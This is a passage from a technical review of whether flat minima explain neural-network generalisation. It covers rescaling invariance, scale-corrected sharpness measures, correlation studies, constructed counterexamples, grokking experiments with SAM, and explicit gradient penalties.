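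- **Several eigenvalues at once.** In a deeper network, if the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, at least r − m of them can be made arbitrarily large together.
- **Worst-case rise.** Rescaling can shrink a layer until a move of length ρ sets all its weights to zero. The network then gives a constant output, however good it was before. In the two-weight model with ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise is about 0.01 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1).
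- **Low-loss volume.** This is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the two-weight model, the region between ab = 0.9 and ab = 1.1 gets narrower as a grows, but its area grows without limit. The measure cannot rank minima at all.

So for any network that generalises well, there is an arbitrarily sharp one that generalises equally well. In the two-weight model, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions on training data, new data and altered inputs.

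The gradient norm away from a minimum has the same defect. The weights (2, 1) and (20, 0.1) both give an output of 2 for x = 1, so both have a loss of 0.5. The gradient is (1, 2) at the first point and (0.1, 20) at the second, so the penalty (γ/2)‖∇L‖² rises from 2.5γ to about 200γ, a factor of 80, even though the two models make identical errors.

Sharpness is even easier to manipulate in networks with normalised weights. Weight normalisation replaces a weight vector with s·v/‖v‖, where s and v are trained separately, so the length of v has no effect on the output. Doubling v divides the curvature with respect to it by four. Rescaling v can therefore make the minimum as sharp or as flat as one likes in these weights without changing the function.

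Dinh and colleagues extend the objection to any change of variables. If the weights are a smooth, invertible function of new parameters, with derivative matrix J, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ. A suitable choice of parameters can make either of two minima the flatter one. They conclude that a statement about flatness means little unless it specifies the parameters.

The objection shows that flatness alone cannot explain generalisation, because rescaling the weights can change flatness without changing the network's predictions. It leaves open whether the minima that training actually finds generalise better when they are flatter.

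### Measures corrected for scale

One reply is to use measures that rescaling cannot affect, such as the adaptive ones. Cheng and colleagues define the adaptive Hessian by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two weights. At (10, 0.1) in the two-weight model, the Hessian entries for a alone, b alone and the pair are 0.01, 100 and 1. After the multiplication all three are 1, as they are at (1, 1). Rescaling raises the curvature in the weights it shrinks, so the products stay the same.

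Kwon and colleagues built this correction into SAM in 2021. Their adaptive SAM allows larger moves in larger weights. At both (2, 1) and (20, 0.1), its uphill move with ρ = 0.1 increases each weight by about 7 per cent, so the two models still compute the same function afterwards. Adaptive SAM therefore corrects the measure of sharpness, but training still depends on the scale because the downhill step uses the ordinary gradient.

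Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness in the same year. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) gives the version for a single layer, usually the last. This measure multiplies the dot product of each pair of rows in the layer's weight matrix by the trace of the corresponding block of the Hessian, and sums the results. For the weight b in the two-weight model, it equals b² times the curvature a², and this product is 1 at both minima.

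*Minimum sharpness* (2021) measures sharpness as the smallest Hessian trace obtainable by rescaling the network. The table compares these measures at the two minima.

| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace of the adaptive Hessian | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum sharpness | 2 | 2 |

These corrections make it possible again to compare networks whose layers have different scales. In the two-weight model, they also remove the apparent benefit of the gradient penalty. In Barrett and Dherin's simulation with y = 0.6, the penalty reduced the final trace from 11.3 to 1.8, but the adaptive trace is 0.72 at every minimum, so the whole reduction came from a change of scale. For larger networks, a fall in the ordinary trace is therefore weak evidence for the second link in the chain unless a corrected measure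 also falls.

Rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Cheng and colleagues warn that a measure invariant to rescaling may not be invariant to other such changes, or well defined in general.

Bradley and colleagues prove that a change of variables alters the shift and the curvature in their shifted-landscape formula in ways that cancel, as in the two-weight example with test answer 1.1. The rescaling objection therefore does not undermine their explanation of how curvature contributes to test loss, but computing the term that contains the shift and curvature requires test data.

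The PAC-Bayes bound partly corrects for rescaling because it combines sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* points out that simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. Consider a linear model with 100 input weights feeding into one output weight, on inputs with independent entries of variance 1. If both layers have length 1, the trace is 101 and the squared norm of all the weights is 2. Multiplying the input weights by √10 and dividing the output weight by √10 reduces the trace to 20 but raises the squared norm to 10.1. The product of the two, which sets the divergence in the simple bound above, is 202 in both cases, so the bound does not improve when the trace falls. Rescaling by 10 instead of √10 raises the product to about 10,100, so the bound becomes much worse at extreme scales even though the function is the same.

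There is also a limit to how flat rescaling can make an ordinary ReLU network. In the two-weight model, it can make the trace arbitrarily large but never lower it below 2. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, used this limit to establish a connection between flatness and generalisation for two-layer networks. They assume random normal inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input, with as many examples as input dimensions and at least as many hidden units. Interpolating networks whose first-layer weights point the wrong way generalise badly, and with ReLU units, rescaling cannot bring their trace below roughly √N times the smallest possible value.

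They also proved that, if the network can closely approximate the true relationship and the labels contain little noise, every interpolating network with a near-minimal trace generalises. This links flatness to generalisation for the flattest solutions, but it does not show that the flatter of two moderately flat solutions generalises better. Schliserman and colleagues constructed problems outside these assumptions where even a perfectly flat minimum generalises badly (see "Tests of the link between flatness and generalisation").

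### Whether training reaches such scales

Another reply is that the examples are artificial, because nobody trains a network and then multiplies one layer by ten. The two-weight model supports this, since gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and finite steps and the gradient penalty shrink it. A run that starts with weights of similar size therefore cannot reach (10, 0.1). Training also cannot settle at (10, 0.1) with a learning rate above 0.02, whereas (1, 1) is stable up to a learning rate of 1.

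*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* tested rescaling a real network during training. Rescaling by a factor of 5 left the function unchanged at first, as expected. But it also created large gradients, so the next SGD steps could change the function. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to stay at badly unbalanced weights for long.

This reply supports comparing the sharpness of networks trained in nearly the same way. It gives less support for comparisons between training methods, because these can unintentionally change the scale of the weights. Batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs within each batch, makes a network insensitive to the scale of the weights just before it. A penalty on the size of the weights will keep shrinking them, which raises the curvature without changing the function. If one network was trained with a stronger weight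 penalty than another, part of the difference in their sharpness may be unrelated to their predictions.

### When the scale itself matters

The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same predictions, but (10, 0.1) is more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each weight raises the average loss by 0.0025 at (1, 1) and by 0.125 at (10, 0.1). If each weight can be off by up to 0.05, as after rounding to one decimal place, the output for x = 1 ranges from 0.90 to 1.10 at the first minimum and from 0.50 to 1.51 at the second.

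For errors of the same absolute size in every weight, the ordinary Hessian trace is therefore the right measure, and the rescaling objection does not apply. This restores the third link in the chain, from flatness to weight robustness, but has no bearing on the second. If rounding instead keeps a fixed number of significant digits, each weight may be off by a percentage of its size. With errors of up to 5 per cent, the output varies between 0.90 and 1.10 at both minima, and the adaptive measures correctly rate them as equally robust.

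## Tests of the link between flatness and generalisation

Scale-corrected measures let researchers test whether flatter trained networks do better on new data. Even a clear correlation would not show that flatness causes better generalisation, because something else in the training might both flatten the minimum and improve the network in another way. A correlation is enough for picking the best of several trained networks, but gradient regularisation tries to improve networks by making them flatter, and that works only if a flatter network generalises better with everything else unchanged.

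### Correlations between sharpness and performance

The best-known early evidence comes from Keskar and colleagues, who compared training on small batches, of roughly 32 to 512 examples, with training on much larger ones. The large-batch networks did worse on new data and ended at sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues attributed both results to the noise in small-batch gradients, which can push the weights out of a sharp minimum where the more accurate large-batch gradients would let them settle. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), the gap in performance on new data seemed to remain even when training continued until the loss stopped improving.

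Batch size affects the number of updates as well as the noise, because larger batches mean fewer updates for a given number of passes through the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments that traced the generalisation gap to the small number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. It also describes training on the ImageNet photograph collection with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. The number of updates could therefore have caused both the sharpness and the poor performance of the large-batch networks.

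Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven training settings (batch size, learning rate, depth, width, dropout, weight decay and optimiser) and trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures that might predict the generalisation gap.

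They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the generalisation gap put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. The best sharpness measure recorded how far the weights could move, each in proportion to its size, before the training error passed 10 per cent. Its τ was 0.48, so it ordered about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. A measure based on the largest singular values of the layers, which had been recommended on theoretical grounds, had a τ of −0.54.

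A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting. One that tracked only the depth of the network, and was otherwise random, would have scored 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in just one setting, and averaged the results. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11, while the best sharpness measure rose to 0.52. The sharpness measure scored 0.74 to 0.82 when the learning rate, weight decay or depth changed, but only 0.15 when the dropout rate changed.

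Jiang and colleagues also tried to test whether sharpness causes poor generalisation or only accompanies it. If a training setting affects sharpness and the generalisation gap separately, sharpness should not help predict the gap once that setting is known. The best sharpness measure still gave some information about the gap after they fixed any one or two settings. It scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random numbers scored less than 0.001. But fixing two settings left five others free to vary, and the test assumes that settings affect the gap only through some measurable property of the network. Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards establishing causes.

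Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from that study, using 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure had at least one set of training conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

### Retests on modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguished the strong hypothesis that sharpness and test error are highly correlated from the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp networks do too. They mainly used adaptive worst-case sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss when each weight may change by up to a small fraction of its size, such as 0.2 per cent. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because otherwise the loss landscapes would differ.

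The first group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mostly separated networks trained with dropout, or a similar technique that skips whole layers, from the rest, and this split did not match the differences in test error.

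The next group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger dataset. Most had been trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary test images, but on images from different sources, such as sketches, the sharper networks did consistently better. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain this by the learning rate. A small learning rate changes CLIP's original features less, and those features work better on unfamiliar images. Small learning rates also tend to leave networks at sharper minima. The learning rate would then affect both sharpness and performance on unfamiliar images, without sharpness causing the better performance.

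They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same task with different random seeds. The copies were almost equally good on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates on one set of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. The correlation between these error rates and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

These networks were larger than those of Jiang and colleagues, and many had not been trained to zero error. To test whether either fact explained the difference in results, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images), flatter networks had lower test errors. Across all the ResNets, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure.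 For the transformers, τ was −0.68 with one version, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error. Neither network size nor incomplete training explained the difference in results.

A diagonal linear network, in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights, illustrates why no single sharpness measure could work everywhere. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. Suppose that the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both fit the training data. The average-case measure is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, while the worst-case measure is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Using either measure involves an assumption about the data, because the average-case measure is the better guide when the true relationship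 involves few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better when it involves many inputs about equally.

### Flatness that comes from confidence

Adaptive measures remove the effect of rescaling between layers, but not the effect of making a classifier more confident. For example, a two-class classifier with a single weight and a score of s for the correct class gives that class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its adaptive curvature is s²p(1 − p). If s is 3, the curvature is about 0.41. Doubling the weight raises s to 6 and lowers the curvature to about 0.09, although the classifier makes the same decisions. Doubling it again raises s to 12 and lowers the curvature to below 0.001.

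Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by stopping all their networks at the same training loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a version of their measure that rescales the scores, and still found no consistent link with test error. The problem is more serious in the study by Mason-Williams and colleagues, where the networks differed in how closely they fitted the training data.

They trained networks with and without three common techniques: weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. For each of ten random seeds, every version started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. They measured sharpness in three ways, including relative flatness, which despite its name is higher at sharper minima. The table gives their averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

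| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generalisation gap (points) | Relative flatness (higher = sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 28.1 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 27.9 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 19.8 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 10.4 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 4,971 |

The order is the reverse of what the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in other architectures, with exceptions. On a harder image dataset, for example, SAM alone slightly lowered both sharpness measures they computed for ResNet18.

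Training accuracy (test accuracy plus the gap) is 100 per cent for plain training but about 98 per cent with augmentation and SAM. The plain networks fit the training images more completely, and probably more confidently, which lowers the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. This could explain much of the hundredfold difference in relative flatness. The result is still evidence against using relative flatness to compare training methods, but it doesn't show that sharpness helps generalisation.

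Mason-Williams and colleagues also plotted 240 trained ResNet18 networks, covering all these methods with two batch sizes and two learning rates. Among the networks trained without the extra techniques, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps. Among those trained with augmentation and SAM, flatter ones did not. Similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the correlation appeared within groups of networks trained in the same way but vanished when they pooled the groups.

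Their explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Giving some of the training points random labels raised sharpness far more, and test accuracy generally fell. A sharp minimum can therefore come from memorised errors or from a task that needs a precise boundary. But moving the rings changes the data, and so the loss landscape, which means the experiment doesn't show whether the flatter of two networks trained on the same dataset generalises better.

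### Constructed examples

For a given architecture and dataset, flatness is not sufficient for generalisation if even one network is as flat as possible and still fails on new data. A correlation between flatness and generalisation across trained networks, even a perfect one, could not show that flatness is sufficient.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) builds such networks for a simple task. Each input is a list of D numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the paper measures sharpness by the Hessian trace.

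At an interpolating solution with the loss ½(output − answer)², the trace is the average over the training examples of the squared length of the gradient of the output. Suppose that only one hidden unit is active on an example. Its value is h and its output weight is v, with vh = ±1. The derivative with respect to v is h. The derivatives with respect to the unit's input weights and bias are v times the inputs and v times 1, and their squares add up to v²(D + 1). The squared length of the gradient is therefore

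h² + (D + 1)/h² ≥ 2√(D + 1)

with equality when h² = √(D + 1). Wen and colleagues proved that the same lower limit holds when several units are active. With D = 30, no interpolating network of this kind can have a trace below about 11.1.

Two very different networks reach the limit and so have the same trace. The first has one hidden unit for each training example, with a bias so negative that the unit is active only on that example. This network fits the training data perfectly and outputs zero for everything else. With 100 training examples and D = 30, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. The second has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers in the input, and is right on every input.

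The memorising network depends on biases. Without a bias, a ReLU unit is active on about half of all inputs, so it cannot respond to only one example. Wen and colleagues proved that, without biases, every flattest solution generalises once there are somewhat more than D training examples. Their proof shows that the flattest solutions also have small weights. If you multiply the length of each hidden unit's input weights by the size of its output weight, the sum of these products stays below a constant.

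They then trained networks with SAM, using batches of one example because SAM reduces the trace in that setting. The table shows their results for four architectures. One of the two normalised versions uses a simplified batch normalisation that rescales the hidden units across the training set, and the other uses a simplified layer normalisation that rescales them within each example.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
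|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, with a condition on the training set | yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. The last row is harder to explain because a memorising network is again among the flattest, yet SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than the trace must have determined which network SAM found. Wen and colleagues do not identify this factor, but conclude that the benefits of SAM cannot come from reducing sharpness alone.

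Schliserman and colleagues found similar failures in a much simpler setting, where the loss is smooth and convex. A straight line between two points on a convex surface never passes below the surface, so every local minimum is also a global one. In this setting, gradient descent and SGD with ordinary step sizes provably generalise as well as possible. Schliserman and colleagues use a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

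One constructed problem has a perfectly flat minimum where the expected loss on new data stays above a fixed constant, while a sharp minimum of the same training loss generalises optimally. Vardhan and colleagues point out that the inputs are made of zeros and ones, and that the same entry is zero in every training example, which helps explain the failure. Changing a weight that acts only through that entry does not change the training loss, so the landscape is flat in that direction, but the change matters for new examples where the entry is 1.

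Schliserman and colleagues also analysed an exact form of SAM, which at each step finds the worst point within a distance r and uses the gradient there. After T steps, it can reach a flat minimum and still have a loss on new data of order η²(r − ρ)²T. With an ordinary learning rate η, this is already a constant when r exceeds ρ by about 1/√T. For ordinary SAM, the corresponding term is η²r²T when ρ is zero, and SAM can also converge to a sharp minimum. For 10,000 steps, 1/√T is 0.01, which is smaller than SAM's usual radius of 0.05. However, the theorem omits constants, and its worst-case problems are unlike image classification.

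Vardhan and colleagues avoid such worst cases by assuming random normal inputs, and they prove that the flattest two-layer networks then generalise. They argue that neither counterexample contradicts their theorem, because both rely on discrete inputs. Their argument holds for the example of Schliserman and colleagues, since a normally distributed entry is almost never exactly zero.

It is less convincing for Wen and colleagues, whose memorising network requires only that each training input be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all. This is almost certain when there are as many random normal inputs as dimensions, the case Vardhan and colleagues study. The memorising network does not contradict their main theorem, which covers networks without biases. But they also say that their results extend to networks with biases, which is hard to reconcile with the memorising network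 because it would have the smallest possible trace on normal inputs as well.

### Grokking: making networks flatter during training

A more direct test of causation is to change a network's flatness during training and see whether its performance on new data changes too. This is easiest in grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. Power and colleagues first described grokking in small networks trained on arithmetic.

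The usual task is modular addition, in which the network must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number such as 97. A small transformer trains on some of the possible pairs and is tested on the others. It soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the test pairs. With weight decay, its accuracy on the test pairs can jump to nearly 100 per cent thousands of epochs later.

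Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained one- and two-layer transformers to add modulo 97 and modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the pairs as training data. Each run used SAM, weight decay, both or neither, and counted as generalising if both training and validation accuracy passed 99 per cent. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, though they covered nine values of ρ, the length of SAM's uphill move. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99 per cent generalised.

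The table gives results for the one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97. Each row covers five runs. The sharpness figures are averages, and sharpness varied widely from run to run.

| Training | Epochs until generalising | Validation accuracy (%) | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness (higher = sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | never | 26 | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM (ρ = 0.75) | never | 36 | 0.00004 | 0.26 |
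| Weight decay | 11,169 | 99.9 | 0.16 | 15 |
| Weight decay and SAM (ρ = 0.75) | 3,290 | 99.8 | 0.92 | 784 |

SAM alone made the network much flatter than plain training did, with a largest eigenvalue more than forty times smaller, but it barely improved accuracy. The networks that generalised were far sharper. The flat networks did better than the roughly 1 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, so they had not purely memorised. They were still nowhere near learning to add.

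The networks trained with SAM alone may be flat partly because their predictions are very confident. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by increasing its weights, which also lowers the curvature. Harwani's figures imply a squared weight norm of about 4,000 for the networks trained with SAM alone and about 1,000 for those trained with SAM and weight decay. Even if this explains some of the flatness, flatness is still not sufficient for generalisation, because SAM found flat minima that did not generalise.

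Combining SAM with weight decay generally sped up generalisation. The one-layer network generalised fastest at ρ = 1, after 2,798 epochs, about a quarter of the number needed with weight decay alone. The advantage shrank as ρ increased further. In two-layer networks, the largest speedups were 2.0 times for modulo 113 and 1.6 times for modulo 97, and one value of ρ slowed generalisation slightly. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so a fourfold reduction in epochs only halves the computation, approximately, and a twofold reduction doesn't save any.

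Harwani found that image classifiers and small language models also reached a set accuracy sooner with larger values of ρ, up to a point. Those networks generalise under ordinary training, so the experiments cannot show whether flatness alone would be enough for generalisation.

### Two networks with equal trace and different weight norms

Harwani uses the same task as Wen and colleagues to explain why weight decay matters and SAM alone does not. Each example has D inputs, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. A scale r sets the size of the weights.

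1. The memorising network has one hidden unit for each of the N training examples. The unit's input weights are r times that example, its bias is −r(D − 1), and its output weight is the correct answer divided by r. On its own example the unit's value is rD − r(D − 1) = r, so the output is correct. Any other input differs in at least one entry, which lowers the unit's input to −r or less, so the unit is off.
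2. The generalising network has four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. A unit's input weights are r times its combination and zero elsewhere, its bias is −r, and its output weight is the product of the combination divided by r. Exactly one unit is active on any input, again with the value r, and the output is always correct.

In both networks, every example activates one unit with value r. The calculation above therefore gives the same Hessian trace for both, r² + (D + 1)/r². Their squared weight norms are

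memorising: N[(D + (D − 1)²)r² + 1/r²]

generalising: 4(3r² + 1/r²)

With D = 30, N = 100 and r = 1, the memorising and generalising networks both have a trace of 32, but their squared weight norms are 87,200 and 16 respectively. A method that uses only the trace cannot distinguish them, while weight decay strongly favours the generalising network. Harwani also describes generalising networks that use more of the inputs than they need. These have more units, but with enough training examples their weight norm is still smaller than the memorising network's.

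Harwani explains the speedup in terms of stability. The trace of the memorising network is spread equally over N eigenvalues, so the largest is 32/100 = 0.32 at r = 1. Weight decay shrinks r, which raises the largest eigenvalue to about 0.49 at r = 0.8. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 5 can stay at a minimum if the largest eigenvalue is below 0.4. Under the simplified version of SAM, the effective curvature λ + γλ² must be below 0.4, and with γ = 1 it is already 0.42 at r = 1. SAM therefore leaves the memorising network before gradient descent does, but only after weight decay has made the weights small enough.

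This explains how SAM can speed up the escape from memorising, but not why training would then reach the generalising network. The Hessian of an interpolating network with one output has at most N positive eigenvalues. The memorising network divides its trace equally among all N, so no interpolating network with the same trace can have a smaller largest eigenvalue. For the four-unit network at r = 1, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 5 could not stay there either. In this model, reaching the generalising network after leaving the memorising one depends on weight decay, or on something the analysis omits.

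### The claim that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from grokking. They compared relative flatness with neural collapse, in which a trained classifier tends to map all inputs of one class to nearly the same point in its last hidden layer. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, this clustering began while the network was still memorising. Relative flatness stayed high, indicating a sharp solution, then dropped steeply just as the network began to generalise.

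Han and colleagues also tested for causation by adding terms to the training loss. When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a term that discouraged clustering, the clustering disappeared, but accuracy and relative flatness hardly changed. They then used a term that rewarded sharpness, as measured by relative flatness. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent for the best ordinary training. For a vision transformer on a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was about 38 per cent instead of 43.

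When Han and colleagues removed the reward after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose sharply, much as in grokking, and relative flatness fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites this result as evidence that relative flatness is the more fundamental property.

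Harwani's networks trained with SAM alone never generalised, yet at most values of ρ their average relative flatness was below 1, where lower means flatter. This does not contradict the claim, because flatness could be necessary without being sufficient. The runs that generalised are stronger evidence against it. One-layer networks trained with SAM and weight decay to add modulo 97 reached nearly perfect accuracy, with an average relative flatness of several hundred or more at every value of ρ but one. Generalisation therefore does not require a low value of this measure in absolute terms, and the networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues in the table above support the same conclusion. However, networks trained with weight decay alone did have a lower value than those trained with neither technique, 15 compared with 27, as Han and colleagues would expect.

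The intervention also changes more than flatness. For cross-entropy loss, the version of relative flatness used in these experiments is, as Harwani writes it, the squared norm of the last layer's weights multiplied by the average over the training examples of

(1 − ‖p‖²)‖φ‖²

where p is the vector of predicted class probabilities and φ is the output of the last hidden layer. With ten classes, 1 − ‖p‖² is 0.9 when the network has no idea of the answer and about 0.02 when it is 99 per cent sure. Rewarding sharpness therefore rewards uncertainty about the training examples, which works directly against learning to classify them. Han and colleagues themselves report that the extra term conflicts with the cross-entropy loss and acts effectively only when uncertainty is high. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from this conflict and not from sharpness as such.

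The same dependence appears in their proof that neural collapse leads to flatness. Their bound on relative flatness shrinks exponentially as the last layer's weights grow, even if the predicted classes stay the same. Very confident networks can therefore have low relative flatness whether or not they classify new images correctly.

Han and colleagues also state conditions under which flatness should matter. The features in the last hidden layer must be representative of the data as a whole, and small changes in those features must not change the correct label. They describe a network that groups its training images perfectly but puts new images in the wrong groups, which could be flat and still generalise badly. In their grokking experiments, their estimate of the features' representativeness improved only when generalisation began, so representativeness could be the cause of generalisation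 as easily as flatness could.

They also found that pushing networks towards sharp minima reliably delayed generalisation, but encouraging flatter minima did not substantially improve it. They suggest that SGD already favours flat minima, leaving little for an extra penalty to add. Jiang and colleagues had warned that such experiments are hard to interpret because researchers cannot switch off the optimiser's implicit regularisation. A penalty on a quantity that does affect generalisation may have no effect because ordinary training already keeps that quantity low.

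## Effect of the penalty on test accuracy

If ordinary training already penalises the gradient norm implicitly, an explicit penalty should help most where the implicit one is weak, as it is with small learning rates and very large batches. Researchers have found gains in test accuracy in both settings. Results are more mixed when they add the penalty to a well-tuned SGD run.

### Small learning rates

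Barrett and Dherin added the penalty explicitly to check their account of gradient descent. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised test accuracy by "more than 12%". They call this an initial demonstration.

A 12 per cent gain was possible only because the baseline was weak. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the unpenalised network must have scored below 90 per cent, whether the gain is a difference in points or a relative increase. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture to 95.7 per cent with a well-tuned SGD recipe.

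Barrett and Dherin also report that the penalty lowered the test error of their two-weight model on a test example with input 0.5 and correct answer 0.6. But all minima of that model make the same predictions and have a test loss of 0.045 on this example, so flatness cannot explain the difference in test error between their runs.

In a more controlled test, Smith and colleagues trained a small wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, a constant learning rate and no momentum. Without an explicit penalty, a learning rate of 1/64 gave the best test accuracy, while a rate 16 times smaller gave the best training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at 1/512 and added a penalty of strength γ on the mean squared norm of the batch gradients. As they raised γ, test accuracy rose to a peak at γ = 1/128 and then fell. That value equals the strength of the implicit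 penalty at a learning rate of 1/64, according to their formula.

They report that the explicit penalty closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates. Runs with a strong penalty also ended with training losses similar to those of runs with a large learning rate. With the penalty, a learning rate of 1/256 gave both the best training accuracy and the best test accuracy.

These results fit the idea that the explicit penalty replaces the implicit one. But Cohen and colleagues suspect that explicit penalties help by lowering the largest curvature at which training is stable, and the two explanations predict different optimal strengths. If the explicit penalty replaces the implicit one, the best γ is half the best learning rate. If it helps by lowering the stability limit, the best γ is the one that lowers the limit at the small learning rate to the level set by the best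 learning rate. We can calculate this γ using the formula λ + γλ². The table compares both predictions with the best γ that Smith and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images for which they used a fully connected network.

| Dataset | Best learning rate without penalty | Best γ if it replaces the implicit penalty | Best γ if it works through the stability limit | Measured best γ |
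|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/64 | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1/32 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.125 |

The CIFAR-10 result matches the replacement account, and the Fashion-MNIST result is closer to the stability account. On Fashion-MNIST, training with the explicit penalty also reached higher test accuracy than training without it at any learning rate. The stability predictions are rough because the formula describes training on the full dataset, and the limit is lower for small batches.

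### Full-batch training

When a batch contains the whole dataset, the disagreement term in the implicit penalty vanishes. Geiping and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy of small-batch SGD without batch noise. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into fixed blocks and penalised the mean squared gradient norm of the blocks. They set γ to half the current learning rate, the strength SGD would supply implicitly, and estimated the penalty's gradient with a finite difference.

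They changed the training recipe for ResNet18 in stages. All the runs in the table use randomly altered copies of the images.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same recipe | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
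| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70 |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 94.97 |
| Clipping and doubled learning rate, no penalty | 3,000 | 93.75 |
| Clipping, doubled learning rate and penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Clipping, doubled learning rate and penalty, blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a set value, here 0.25. The best full-batch run recovers 20.3 points over the plain one. Longer training with the new schedule accounts for 11.9 of these points, clipping for 6.5, and the penalty and doubled learning rate together for the last 1.8.

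At an unchanged learning rate, the penalty added 0.85 points with blocks of 128 and 1.1 with blocks of 32. Doubling the learning rate helped only with the penalty. Because γ is tied to the learning rate, doubling it also doubled the strength of the penalty, so the ablation does not separate the effects of a stronger penalty and larger steps. The last stage added only 1.8 points, but this removed about 30 per cent of the remaining errors.

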